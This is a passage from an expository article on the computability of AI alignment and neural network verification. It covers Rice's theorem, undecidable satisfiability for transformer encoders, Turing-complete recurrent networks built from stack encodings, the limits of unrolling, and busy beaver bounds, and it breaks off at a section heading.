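In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply this reasoning to AI systems in general. They argue that guaranteed halting also makes other non-trivial properties decidable, especially alignment, by which they mean that every output passes a given test. The journal version is *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025).

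The first two steps are correct, but the third does not follow from them. They show only that the usual proof of Rice's theorem fails, because it needs a program T that may run forever. Another proof might still prove undecidability, and such proofs exist for many classes of programs that always halt.

### A program that always halts and has an undecidable property

Take any Turing machine M and any input *w*, and define a function *f* on the whole numbers:

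*f*(*t*) = 1 if M halts on *w* within *t* steps, and 0 otherwise.

To compute *f*(*t*), a program runs M on *w* for *t* steps and checks whether M has halted. This takes finite time for each *t*, so the program always halts. If M halts after 1,000 steps, the program outputs 0 for every *t* up to 999 and 1 from then on. If M never halts, every output is 0.

The program therefore outputs 1 for some *t* exactly when M halts on *w*. An algorithm that could decide, for every program of this form, whether it ever outputs 1 would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. Each run finishes, but there are infinitely many values of *t* to try, and a 1 could still appear after any finite number of 0s.

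Matos (2016), in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions*, uses this construction to show that many questions about primitive recursive functions are undecidable. One is whether a function always gives different outputs for different inputs. Let *g*(0) = 0, and for larger *n* let *g*(*n*) be *n* if *f*(*n* − 1) = 0, and 0 otherwise. If M never halts, *g*(*n*) is always *n*. If M halts after 1,000 steps, *g*(1001) is 0, the same as *g*(0). Deciding whether *g* ever repeats an output would therefore decide whether M halts. Two other undecidable questions are whether a function is always 0 and whether two functions are equal. Deciding whether a function's outputs include every whole number is harder still, and no algorithm could do it even with the answers to all halting problems.

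### What termination does make possible

Rice's conclusion that every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable does not hold for programs that always halt. To find out whether such a program outputs 7 on input 3, we can run it on 3 and look. The same method decides any property that depends on a finite list of inputs known in advance. As Matos points out, Rice's theorem is false for primitive recursive functions.

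Hoyrup (2015), in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, identifies exactly which properties are decidable for any class of always-halting programs that an algorithm can list, including programs for the functions computable in polynomial time. Some decidable properties can be settled by a finite number of outputs. Others can't, and an example is easiest to describe if the programs in the class are numbered. A function has the property if, for every *n*, some program numbered *n* or lower produces the same first *n* outputs. To decide this for program number 50, we only need to check the values of *n* below 50, because from 50 onwards the program itself meets the condition. The check is finite, but no finite list of outputs could guarantee the property, since the next output might be one that no low-numbered program produces. Hoyrup proves that all decidable properties can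 be built from these two kinds, which means that "never outputs 7" is undecidable because it can't be built from them.

Termination also makes some undecidable questions easier. If two always-halting programs compute different functions, running both on each input in turn will eventually expose a difference. For programs in general, no procedure can confirm every difference, because one program may run forever on the inputs where the other gives an answer.

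Melo and colleagues recommend another way to use termination. Because the network always finishes, a filter can test each output and replace any that fails with an approved default. Every output that leaves the system then passes the test, whatever the network computes. The filter provides this guarantee, so nobody has to decide a property of the network. However, a computer must be able to carry out the test, which Melo and colleagues consider the main difficulty.

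### Transformer encoders

The program for *f* is not a neural network. But some neural networks also halt on every input while accepting inputs of unlimited length, and *transformer encoders* are an important example. The transformer is the architecture behind most language models. An encoder reads a whole text in one pass and can classify it, for instance as spam. (Transformers that generate text step by step need a separate analysis.) It works like this:

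1. Replace each symbol of the text with a vector that represents the symbol and its position.
2. At each position, calculate a score for every position in the text, convert the scores into weights that add up to 1, and take the weighted average of the vectors. This step is called *attention*.
3. Use a small feed-forward network to combine this average with the position's old vector into a new one.
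4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of layers, then calculate the output from the vector at the last position.

There are two common ways to set the weights. *Softmax* makes each weight proportional to *e* raised to the power of the score, so every position has some influence. *Hardmax* divides the weight equally among the positions with the highest score and gives the rest zero weight. Either way, a text of *n* symbols requires *n*² scores for each use of attention, so the encoder always finishes but needs more computation for longer texts.

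In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study the *satisfiability* problem, which is to decide whether any text makes a given encoder output 1. It is the counterpart of reachability, and many practical questions contain it, such as whether a spam filter would ever accept a message that includes certain malicious keywords. Sälzer et al. prove that satisfiability is undecidable for a class of encoders that use hardmax, ReLU networks and a position code containing both the position *i* and the sum 0 + 1 + … + *i*.

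### The tiling proof

The proof starts from a tiling puzzle. The player has a finite set of tile types, with unlimited copies of each, and lays tiles in rows of one tile, two tiles, three tiles and so on. The rules specify the first and last tiles, which types may go next to each other in a row, and which may go directly below which. The problem is to decide whether the player can lay some finite number of complete rows that obey all the rules.

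No algorithm can solve this puzzle for every set of rules, because tiles can represent the squares of a Turing machine's tape. Each row shows the tape one step later than the row above, and the rules allow only changes that follow the machine's table. A complete tiling therefore records a run that halts.

A text can list the tiles row by row. The positions in the text, starting from 0, correspond to places in the tiling as follows:

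| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 0 | | | |
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 | | |
| Row 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | |
| Row 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

For any set of rules, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange build a four-layer encoder that checks such a text. The first two layers compute each tile's row and column. Row *r* begins at position 0 + 1 + … + *r*, which is why the position code includes these sums. For example, row 3 begins at position 6, so position 7 is in row 3, column 1.

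In the third layer, attention fetches the tiles that each tile must match. For the tile at position *k* in row *r*, these are the next tile in the text, at position *k* + 1, and the tile below, at position *k* + *r* + 1. For example, the tile below position 7 in row 3 is at position 11, in row 4, column 1. ReLU networks then compare each pair with the rules. The fourth layer collects the results at the last position, where the encoder outputs 1 only if every check succeeded.

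So the encoder outputs 1 on at least one text exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The text already contains the Turing machine's whole run, so the encoder only has to check it. The program for *f* works similarly, with *t* as a proposed number of steps. In both cases, checking one proposal always ends, but the search for a correct one may not.

### Less precise numbers and softmax

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that satisfiability remains undecidable even without infinitely precise numbers. *Logarithmic precision* is enough, where the number of bits grows in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length. In a text of a million symbols, a position fits into 20 bits and the sum of all positions into 39. These numbers of bits are small, but they grow without limit as texts get longer.

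Practical transformers use softmax, and Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange left open whether their result extends to it. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) answered this in *The Counting Power of Transformers* by proving that satisfiability is undecidable for softmax encoders with just two attention layers, even without information about positions. Such an encoder can't check the order of tiles, so the proof instead uses Hilbert's tenth problem, the undecidable problem of determining whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers.

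A text can represent a proposed solution to an equation by how often each symbol occurs. For the equation *x*² = 2*y*² + 1, a text with three *a*'s and two *b*'s represents *x* = 3 and *y* = 2. With an end marker, the text has six symbols. If all attention scores are equal, softmax gives a plain average, so one attention layer can calculate the fraction of symbols that are *a*'s, which is 3/6. A ReLU network keeps this value at the positions with an *a* and replaces it with 0 elsewhere. Averaging again gives (3 × 3/6)/6 = 9/36, the square of the fraction. The encoder obtains 4/36 for the *b*'s and 1/36 for the end marker in the same way. It can then check that 9/36 = 2 × 4/36 + 1/36, which means the text represents a solution. The equation has a solution exactly when the encoder accepts some text.

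The researchers also trained softmax encoders to compare the number of *b*'s with powers of the number of *a*'s, up to the fifth. Accuracy was about 99% on texts of up to 500 symbols and at least 94% on texts of 501 to 1,000. Encoders can therefore learn to approximate such comparisons, though the undecidability proof needs exact ones.

### How satisfiability becomes decidable

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange identify two restrictions that make satisfiability decidable. One is to limit the length of the text to *n* symbols. An algorithm can then try every text, which works for any encoder that a computer can run. With a vocabulary of 50,000 symbols, though, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts of length 1,000.

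The complexity of satisfiability depends on how the limit *n* is written. If *n* is written in unary, as a row of *n* strokes, satisfiability is NP-complete for the expressive class, and an accepted text is a certificate of reasonable size. If *n* is written in binary, the certificate can be exponentially longer than the statement of the problem, as with the bit widths of quantised networks, and satisfiability is NEXP-complete. NEXP is like NP but allows exponential time for checking certificates, and NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

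Proving that a bad output never occurs also remains difficult when the length is bounded. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) considers transformers with finite arithmetic, two attention layers and an explicit length limit. For these transformers, deciding whether no permitted text produces a given output is coNP-complete.

The other restriction is to compute with a fixed number of bits, however long the text is. With 8 bits, a position counter must either start again after 256 values or stay at its maximum, so it cannot give every position in a large tiling a different value. For encoders whose position code repeats regularly, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that any sufficiently long accepted text contains a piece that can be cut out without changing the output. So if such an encoder accepts any text, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential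 in the encoder's size. An algorithm only has to check texts up to that length, so fixed-width arithmetic has the effect of a length limit.

Restricting attention can have a similar effect. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study encoders in which each position takes information from only one other position at a time. Because these encoders don't average over ever longer texts, only finitely many different vectors can occur in each layer, even with exact fractions. Satisfiability is decidable but EXPSPACE-complete, so deciding it can require exponential memory. For some of these encoders, the length of the shortest accepted text is doubly exponential in the encoder's size.

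| Type of encoder | Text length | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| Expressive class, exact numbers | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Expressive class, logarithmic precision | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Two softmax layers, no position code | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Expressive class | At most *n*, in unary | NP-complete |
| Expressive class | At most *n*, in binary | NEXP-complete |
| Fixed-width, repeating position code | Unlimited | Decidable, in NEXP |
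| Fixed-width, any position code | Unlimited | Decidable, at least as hard as NEXP |
| Attention to one position at a time | Unlimited | EXPSPACE-complete |

### What makes feed-forward networks decidable

Every encoder in the table halts on every text, so termination can't separate the decidable cases from the undecidable ones. It also isn't why feed-forward networks are decidable. Their decidability depends on the size of their inputs or the kind of arithmetic they perform.

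To check a feed-forward network, Melo and colleagues themselves assume that inputs have exactly *L* bits, and they test all 2ᴸ of them. Limiting the input size would also make the question about *f* decidable. If *t* has to fit into 32 bits, a single run with the largest possible *t* shows whether the program ever outputs 1.

If the inputs are exact real numbers, the decision procedure instead solves a linear program for each on/off pattern. A fixed number of operations would not by itself make the problem decidable. Evaluating a given polynomial always ends after a fixed number of additions and multiplications, but whether its value is 0 for some whole numbers is undecidable in general. A ReLU network multiplies its signals only by constants, so its reachability problem stays decidable even if the inputs have to be whole numbers.

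A fixed time limit is a stronger condition than termination. Melo and colleagues suggest adding a counter that forces an AI agent to stop after a set number of steps. A Turing machine that must answer yes or no within 1,000 steps can read at most 1,000 squares of its tape, so only finitely many inputs need checking. The program for *f* has no fixed time limit, since its running time grows with *t*.

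Gumbau Mezquita objects to Melo and colleagues on different grounds, arguing that restricting systems to finite, halting ones makes safety decidable only for one fixed structure at a time. This understates the result for feed-forward networks, because a single algorithm decides reachability for ReLU networks of every size. The objection does apply to proving that a design is safe at all sizes at once. Gumbau Mezquita cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a logical sentence is true in every finite structure. The proof represents a Turing machine's run as a finite grid of times and tape squares. A grid that ends in a halting state exists exactly when the machine halts. Any one grid is easy to check, but there is no upper limit on how large the grid may need to be.

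## Do recurrent networks fall under Rice's theorem?

A recurrent network can run forever, like a Turing machine. For Rice's theorem to apply, an algorithm must also be able to translate every Turing machine into an equivalent network. A Turing machine's tape can grow without limit, but a recurrent network has a fixed number of neurons, so the translation has to fit an unlimited amount of information into a fixed-length list of numbers.

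Any program can be translated into a recurrent network whose numbers are exact fractions, so Rice's theorem applies in full to these networks. The translation fails if each number has a fixed number of bits. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, it fails after the network has stored about a dozen symbols.

### Storing a stack in one number

Siegelmann and Sontag (1991), in *Turing computability with neural nets*, showed that a finite recurrent network can simulate a universal Turing machine, though exponentially more slowly than the machine itself. *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) gave a faster construction, which keeps the tape in *stacks*. A stack is a list that a machine can change only at one end, the top. The machine can read the top symbol, *push* a new symbol onto the top, or *pop* the top symbol off.

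The neurons use an activation function *s* that turns negative numbers into 0 and numbers above 1 into 1, and leaves the rest unchanged. Two ReLU neurons can compute *s*, because *s*(*x*) = max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 1).

To store a stack of bits in one number *q*, write the bits after the point in base 4, starting with the top of the stack. Use the digit 1 for the bit 0 and the digit 3 for the bit 1. An empty stack is *q* = 0. The stack operations then become short formulas:

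- **Read the top bit:** top = *s*(4*q* − 2)
- **Pop:** replace *q* with 4*q* − 2 top − 1
- **Push the bit *b*:** replace *q* with *q*/4 + (2*b* + 1)/4
- **Test for emptiness:** *s*(4*q*) is 0 if the stack is empty and 1 otherwise

They need only addition, multiplication by constants and clipping, which are the operations that a layer of neurons performs. For example, the stack 1, 0, 1 has the base-4 digits 3, 1, 3, so *q* = 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64. Popping it three times gives:

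| Stack | *q* | 4*q* − 2 | Top bit | *q* after popping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1 | 55/64 | 23/16 | 1 | 7/16 |
| 0, 1 | 7/16 | −1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Pushing a 1 back onto the stack 0, 1 gives 7/64 + 3/4 = 55/64, the original number.

Ordinary binary digits would not work. Numbers just below 1/2 start with 0 and numbers just above it start with 1, so a function that reads the first digit has to jump at 1/2. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2025) pointed out in *A Universal Uniform Approximation Theorem for Neural Networks* that ReLU networks can't make that jump because they compute only continuous functions. With the digits 1 and 3, a stack with a 0 on top has a code between 1/4 and 1/2, and a stack with a 1 on top has a code between 3/4 and 1. No code lies between 1/2 and 3/4, so a function that reads the top digit can rise gradually from 0 to 1 there.

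### Two stacks make a tape

Two stacks can represent a Turing machine's tape. The left stack holds the squares to the left of the head, with the nearest on top. The right stack holds the scanned square and everything to its right, with the scanned square on top. To write a symbol and move right, the simulation pops the scanned symbol off the right stack and pushes the new symbol onto the left one. To write a symbol and move left, it replaces the top of the right stack, then pops a symbol off the left stack and pushes it onto the right one. An empty stack represents the blank squares beyond the used part of the tape.

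Suppose the tape contains 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and the head is on the middle square. The left stack is 0, 1, with the code 7/16, and the right stack is 1, 0, 1, with the code 55/64. If the machine writes a 0 and moves right, the left stack becomes 0, 0, 1, with the code 23/64, and the right stack becomes 0, 1, with the code 7/16.

Other neurons record the machine's current state and work out which rule applies. The remaining difficulty is that a neuron adds its inputs but can't multiply them together, so it can't switch an operation on by multiplying its result by 1 or off by multiplying it by 0. Siegelmann and Sontag use large negative numbers instead. Let *c* be 1 if the rule says to pop the stack and 0 if it says to leave the stack alone. The new value of *q* is

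*s*( *s*(4*q* − 2 top + 3*c* − 4) + *s*(*q* − *c*) )

If *c* = 1, the first term is the popped stack and the second is 0. If *c* = 0, the first term is 0 because 4*q* is never more than 4, and the second is *q*. For the stack 1, 0, 1, the formula gives 7/16 when *c* = 1 and 55/64 when *c* = 0.

The network takes four steps for each step of the Turing machine. Siegelmann and Sontag estimate that 1,058 neurons are enough to simulate a universal machine, and they call this estimate very conservative. The input can also arrive one bit at a time, with a few extra neurons to push each bit onto a stack.

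### Simulation with four neurons per layer

Much narrower networks have the same power. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, apply a ReLU network *N* repeatedly to its own output, so that *x*ₖ₊₁ = *N*(*x*ₖ). The state *x* consists of four numbers between 0 and 1, and no layer of *N* has more than four neurons. For every Turing machine M, an algorithm can quickly construct a network of this kind that simulates M exactly. The number of times the network has to run is proportional to M's running time. The four numbers have different jobs:

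- *x*₁ stores the tape to the left of the head.
- *x*₂ stores M's current state, followed by the scanned square and the tape to its right.
- *x*₃ holds intermediate results.
- *x*₄ is a flag that marks invalid inputs.

It follows that reachability for these networks is RE-complete if the number of steps is unlimited, so it is exactly as hard as the halting problem and therefore undecidable. If some starting point leads into the target region, an algorithm can eventually confirm it by checking one step, then two, then three, because each check is decidable. If none does, the search may never end.

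The problem is undecidable even with a single starting point. Bournez and colleagues' proof starts the network from the code for M's initial state and an empty tape. The target region contains the codes in which M has reached its final state, so the network enters it exactly when M halts. If M is a universal machine, a single network with fixed weights can simulate every program on every input, so no algorithm can decide, for every starting point, whether that network will reach the target.

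The flag *x*₄ is needed when the starting region is a box with some width in every direction, as in most verification problems. Almost every point in such a box is an invalid code, with a 0 or a 2 among its base-4 digits. The simulation has no defined meaning for these points, and one of them might reach the target even though M never halts. The network can't convert them to valid codes first, because it computes a continuous function. There are invalid numbers between any two valid codes, so a continuous function that maps every point of a box to a valid code must map them all to the same one.

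Instead, the network checks the first digit of each stored piece of tape before it uses it. For a stored number *x*, let *z* = 4*x* and calculate

err(*z*) = max(0, 1 − *z*) + max(0, ½ − |*z* − 5/2|)

This error is 0 when *z* lies between 1 and 2 or between 3 and 4, the ranges for the first digits 1 and 3, and positive otherwise. The network then replaces the flag *x*₄ with the larger of *x*₄ and the error, so the flag never decreases. The number 1/3 is a valid code because its base-4 digits are all 1, and it gives *z* = 4/3 and an error of 0. The number 1/8 has the base-4 digits 0 and 2. Its *z* is 1/2, so the flag rises to at least 1/2 and stays positive. Since the target region requires *x*₄ = 0, a run that starts from 1/8 can never reach it.

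Each step of the simulation brings new digits to the front, so the network checks the code one digit at a time. An invalid digit that never reaches the front doesn't raise the flag, but it doesn't affect the simulation either.

### From reachability to Rice's theorem

Reachability is undecidable, but it isn't a semantic property, because two networks can compute the same function while their neurons go through different values on the way. Siegelmann and Sontag show that it is also undecidable whether a given neuron ever has the value 0, and whether a network ever settles into a state that no longer changes. These aren't semantic properties either, for the same reason. Rice's theorem concerns the functions that networks compute, so applying it requires a rule for what counts as an input, an output and the end of a run.

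Siegelmann and Sontag's construction provides one:

1. At the start, the first neuron holds the code of the input word, and all the others are 0.
2. The network halts when its second neuron becomes 1. Until then, that neuron stays at 0.
3. At that moment, the first neuron holds the code of the output word.

If the second neuron never becomes 1, the network has no output for that input. We can apply the same rule to every network with rational weights, and also count a run as having no output if it ends with an invalid code in the first neuron. Every such network then computes a partial function.

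Rice's theorem requires two translations, and both exist. A Turing machine can simulate a network by doing the network's arithmetic with exact fractions and monitoring the second neuron. In the other direction, an algorithm can turn any Turing machine's rule table into a network using the two-stack construction. Every non-trivial semantic property of these networks is therefore undecidable, including whether the network halts on every input, whether it ever produces a forbidden output and whether it gives similar outputs for similar inputs.

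The translation from Turing machines depends on the halting rule. If networks had to answer as soon as they had read their input, they would always halt.

The activation function matters too. If every neuron could output only 0 or 1, each network would have finitely many states, so an algorithm could detect every endless loop and decide these questions.

### Dantsin and Wolpert's theorem for "RNN machines"

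Dantsin and Wolpert prove Rice's theorem for recurrent networks directly, but their definition of a recurrent network is unusual. Their "RNN machine" is a small computer with an unlimited supply of registers, each of which is empty or holds a whole number of any size. It follows a list of instructions of two types:

- Four instructions come from the *abacus machine*, a simple model of a computer that is equivalent to the Turing machine. They halt the machine, set a register to 0, add 1 to a register or subtract 1 from it. If an addition or subtraction is impossible, for example because the register is empty, the machine jumps to another instruction.
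- Three instructions are typical of neural networks. They add two vectors, multiply a vector by a matrix, or apply ReLU to every entry of a vector. Each fraction in a vector takes up three registers, for its sign, numerator and denominator.

The inputs and outputs of an RNN machine are sequences of vectors. To compare them with those of Turing machines, Dantsin and Wolpert assign each sequence a unique whole number. The proof then has three parts.

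**Every RNN machine has an equivalent Turing machine (Lemma 3).** The Turing machine decodes a whole number into a sequence of vectors, follows the RNN machine's instructions and encodes the result. It can follow the vector instructions because they are just arithmetic with fractions.

**Every Turing machine has an equivalent RNN machine (Lemma 4).** Abacus machines and Turing machines are equivalent, so the proof can start from an abacus program. The RNN machine converts its input vectors into a whole number, runs the abacus program on that number and converts the result back into vectors.

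**Every non-trivial semantic property of RNN machines is undecidable (Theorem 5).** The two lemmas provide the translations *f* and *g*, so the general form of Rice's theorem applies.

The proof is correct, but it shows little about neural networks. In Lemma 4, the RNN machine runs the abacus program with the abacus instructions that are already part of the machine's definition. The simulation doesn't use matrix multiplication or ReLU. If we replaced the three vector instructions with instructions for shuffling a deck of cards, the same argument would prove Rice's theorem for the resulting machines.

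An RNN machine can also do things that a recurrent network can't. It can use more and more registers as it runs, while a network has a fixed number of neurons. It can jump between instructions instead of applying the same layers at every step, as a network does. It also reads its matrices from registers that the program can overwrite, so its weights may change during a run.

Dantsin and Wolpert wanted a definition simple enough to analyse precisely but broad enough to cover the networks used in practice, and they found the existing ones unsuitable. Their model does apply to a neural network inside an ordinary program that can loop and store data freely, but in such a system the program alone is enough to cause the undecidability.

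Siegelmann and Sontag's construction simulates Turing machines with a fixed set of neurons, fixed weights, and only weighted sums and clipping. If this construction replaces Lemma 4, Dantsin and Wolpert's conclusion holds for recurrent networks in the usual sense, provided that the arithmetic is exact. Dantsin and Wolpert's examples also carry over. One is robustness. Another concerns networks that sort their inputs into a finite number of groups, and the property is whether inputs in the same group are closer to each other than to inputs in other groups. This property is semantic because two networks that compute the same function form the same groups.

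### Networks that stop at the end of their input

Recurrent networks for language often stop computing when the input ends. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) studies networks with one ReLU layer and rational weights that read a text one symbol at a time. At each step, the network gives a probability to every symbol that could come next, including a marker for the end of the text. The text's weight is the product of the probabilities given to its symbols and to the end marker. For example, if the only symbol is *a* and the network always gives *a* and the end marker probability 1/2 each, the empty text has weight 1/2, *a* has weight 1/4 and *aa* has weight 1/8.

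These networks halt on every text, and an algorithm can calculate the weight of any given text to any number of digits. Rice's theorem in its full form therefore doesn't apply to them. Chen and colleagues nevertheless prove that four problems are undecidable:

- **Consistency:** deciding whether the weights of all finite texts add up to 1, as probabilities should.
- **Equivalence:** deciding whether two networks give every text the same weight.
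- **Minimisation:** finding the smallest network that gives the same weights.
- **Best text:** finding the text with the highest weight, which a translation system needs in order to output the most likely translation.

The consistency problem shows how a network can run a Turing machine without any extra time. The network reads a text that consists only of *a*'s and simulates one step of a machine M for each *a*. It also keeps two numbers. The first, *c*, counts the steps, starting from 1. The second, *g*, stays at 0 until M halts and then grows by 3 at each step. The network gives *a* the score *c* and the end marker the score *g* − *c*. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and the text ends at the current step with probability

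1 / (1 + *e*²ᶜ⁻ᵍ)

If M never halts, *g* is always 0. The probability of ending is then about 12% at the first step, 1.8% at the second and 0.2% at the third, and it keeps shrinking so fast that the weights of all finite texts add up to less than 0.15. The rest of the probability belongs to a text that never ends. If M halts, *g* grows by 3 per step from then on, while 2*c* grows by 2. The probability of ending then approaches 1, so the weights of all finite texts add up to 1. The network is therefore consistent exactly when M halts.

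If a network is known to be consistent, finding the best text is decidable. An algorithm can go through all texts in order of length and add up their weights. It can stop once the remaining probability is smaller than the highest weight so far, because no other text can then have a higher weight. But the search may take extremely long, since Chen and colleagues show that no computable function of the network's size limits the length of the best text. If only texts of at most polynomial length are allowed, the problem is NP-complete.

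### Finding the weights

Training a recurrent network can be undecidable too. *On the Non-Existence of a Universal Learning Algorithm for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wiklicky, 1993) studies the *loading problem*, which is to find weights that make a network of a given design produce the right output for every example in a given list. Wiklicky proves that no algorithm can solve this problem for all recurrent networks, because it is equivalent to Hilbert's tenth problem, which is undecidable.

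This is a different kind of result from Rice's theorem, because the weights are unknown and the examples are given. Wiklicky's basic model also includes neurons that multiply their inputs, which the other networks in this section don't have. The result is about finding a method that fits the examples perfectly for every network design, while engineers usually accept some errors and train one particular design.

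### How much precision the simulation needs

All the simulations in this section depend on exact arithmetic. Each stack symbol is stored as a base-4 digit, which takes two bits, so a single neuron storing a stack of a million symbols needs two million bits of precision. Simulating a Turing machine's unlimited memory this way therefore requires unlimited precision.

A small example shows what happens when the bits run out. In binary, the code 55/64 for the stack 1, 0, 1 is 0.110111. If a computer keeps only four significant bits, it rounds this number to 0.1110, or 7/8. The formulas still give the right answers at first:

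| Number of pops so far | Correct *q* | Rounded *q* | Top bit from the rounded *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55/64 | 7/8 | 1 |
| 1 | 7/16 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 (empty) | 1 | 1 |

After three pops the stack should be empty, but the rounded number is 1, and popping it gives 4 − 2 − 1 = 1 again. The network therefore keeps reading 1s that were never on the stack. If the bottom symbol had been a 0, rounding would have removed it from the stack.

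The same thing happens on real hardware, but after more pushes. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has a 24-bit *significand*, the part that stores its digits, so it can hold twelve symbols. The thirteenth push damages the symbol at the bottom of the stack. A 64-bit number has a 53-bit significand and can hold 26 symbols.

In *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks*, Bates (2026) turned the construction into working code and ran into this limit. One version uses base 4 with 32-bit numbers and handles typical short inputs. Another needs only one layer per step but uses base 40. Computers store numbers in binary, so dividing by 4 is exact, while dividing by 40 usually causes a rounding error. Each pop then makes the error 40 times larger. Bates calculates that even with 64-bit numbers, only about nine pops are reliable, which is enough to check whether eight parentheses are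 correctly paired.

More careful rounding can't remove the limit. A pop has to multiply the stored number by 4 to bring the next symbol to the front, which also multiplies any error by 4, so an error of ε grows to about 4ᵏε after *k* pops. Digital computers normally prevent such growth by rounding each signal back to the nearest permitted value. Bournez and colleagues explain that this doesn't work here because two stacks that differ only far below the top have almost the same code, so no fixed margin separates the permitted values.

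Some networks can't magnify small differences, because their designers have limited the weights so that a step never moves two states further apart. Bournez and colleagues believe reachability is easier for such networks, but they haven't proved it.

A recurrent network with a fixed number of bits per neuron is a finite-state machine, and no algorithm can translate every Turing machine into a finite-state machine. Rice's theorem therefore covers recurrent networks that compute with exact fractions, but not the 32-bit networks that engineers run.

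## Does unrolling a recurrent network make it decidable?

Recurrent networks with exact arithmetic can simulate every Turing machine, yet engineers routinely turn them into feed-forward networks, for which reachability is decidable, by *unrolling* (or unfolding) them. Any T steps of a recurrent network compute the same function as a feed-forward network made of T copies of it. The algorithms for feed-forward networks can therefore settle questions about any number of steps chosen in advance, but many questions about recurrent networks don't fix the number of steps.

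### Three copies of a network

For T = 3, the formula for one step of a recurrent ReLU network becomes three formulas:

*h*₁ = max(0, *Wh*₀ + *Ux*₁ + *b*)

*h*₂ = max(0, *Wh*₁ + *Ux*₂ + *b*)

*h*₃ = max(0, *Wh*₂ + *Ux*₃ + *b*)

Together they describe a feed-forward network with three layers. The first layer receives the starting state *h*₀ and the input *x*₁. The second receives the first layer's result and *x*₂, and the third receives the second layer's result and *x*₃. All three layers have the same weights, and the network takes the whole input sequence at once. Since *x*₂ and *x*₃ aren't used until the second and third layers, *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) adds dummy neurons that carry such values through the earlier layers unchanged.

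Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, use the counter network with *W* = *U* = 1 and *b* = 0 as their example. Starting from 0, its unrolled form for three steps is

*h*₃ = max(0, max(0, max(0, *x*₁) + *x*₂) + *x*₃)

The inputs 0.5, 1.5 and −1 give 0.5, then 2, then 1, exactly as in the recurrent version.

Suppose every input lies between −3 and 3, and we want to know whether the state can reach 16 within five steps. It can't, because each step adds at most 3, so five steps add at most 15. A verifier for feed-forward networks can prove this from five copies of the counter. But the proof for T = 5 doesn't extend to T = 6, because six inputs of 3 take the state to 18.

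Checking an unrolled network also takes a lot of computation. If it has *T* copies of *n* neurons each, it has *nT* neurons and up to 2ⁿᵀ on/off patterns. Real input sequences can have hundreds of steps, and Jacoby and colleagues conclude that the method suits only small networks and short sequences.

### Choosing T

For any number of steps T, there is a feed-forward network that matches the recurrent network for T steps, but there may be no single feed-forward network that matches it for every T. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) therefore describes a recurrent network as an infinite family of networks without loops.

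According to the same textbook, the number of steps is usually easy to work out from the input. A network that reads one word at a time takes ten steps for a ten-word sentence. T = 10 is therefore enough for all sentences of up to ten words, but no fixed T is enough for a question about sentences of every length. The language networks that Chen and colleagues studied stop as soon as the text ends, yet it is undecidable whether two of them always assign a text the same weight.

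The lack of a common T doesn't by itself make a question undecidable. Consider a network that counts down:

*h*ₜ = max(0, *h*ₜ₋₁ − 1)

Starting from 7, the network reaches 0 after seven steps. If we unroll it for T steps, a start at T + 1 takes longer than that, so no unrolled network covers every starting point. Yet it is trivial to decide whether this network ever reaches 0, because it always does.

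For a single reachability question, a large enough T always exists. If the network can enter the target region, T can be the number of steps in one run that does so. If it can't, any T works. But no algorithm can calculate a large enough T from the network's weights and the two regions. If one could, we could decide reachability by unrolling the network T times and checking, but reachability without a time limit is undecidable.

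### Why no formula for T is large enough

The busy beaver function S(*n*), the longest running time of any *n*-state machine that halts, shows how large T may have to be. Blanchard and colleagues list the known values:

| States | Largest number of steps before halting |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 107 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 |

No algorithm computes S(*n*) for every *n*, and the same argument shows that no computable function, however fast it grows, is an upper bound on S(*n*). If an algorithm computed some *g*(*n*) that was never smaller than S(*n*), we could again solve the halting problem by running any *n*-state machine for *g*(*n*) steps, since a machine still running after that would run forever.

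The same is true of T. An algorithm can turn each machine into a recurrent network, four neurons wide, that takes a number of steps proportional to the machine's running time. A computable limit on T would therefore give a computable limit on S(*n*). Chen and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that no computable function of a network's size limits the length of its highest-weighted text. For a machine that halts, their network gives the highest weight to a text longer than the machine's running time.

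The numbers become unmanageable even for small machines. According to BusyBeaverWiki, a six-state machine found in June 2025 shows that S(6) exceeds 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8. Here 10↑↑8 is a tower of eight 10s, each one the exponent of the 10 below it. That number is the height of a second tower of 10s, whose value is the height of a third. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) notes that writing such numbers out in standard notation is physically impossible. The machine has only twelve rules, and a small recurrent network can simulate it, but nobody could build that network unrolled for enough steps to reach the halt.

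Even when T is large enough, it can be hard to tell that it is. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the record five-state machine in 1989, but more than thirty years passed before anyone proved that no five-state machine that halts runs longer.

### What a time limit costs

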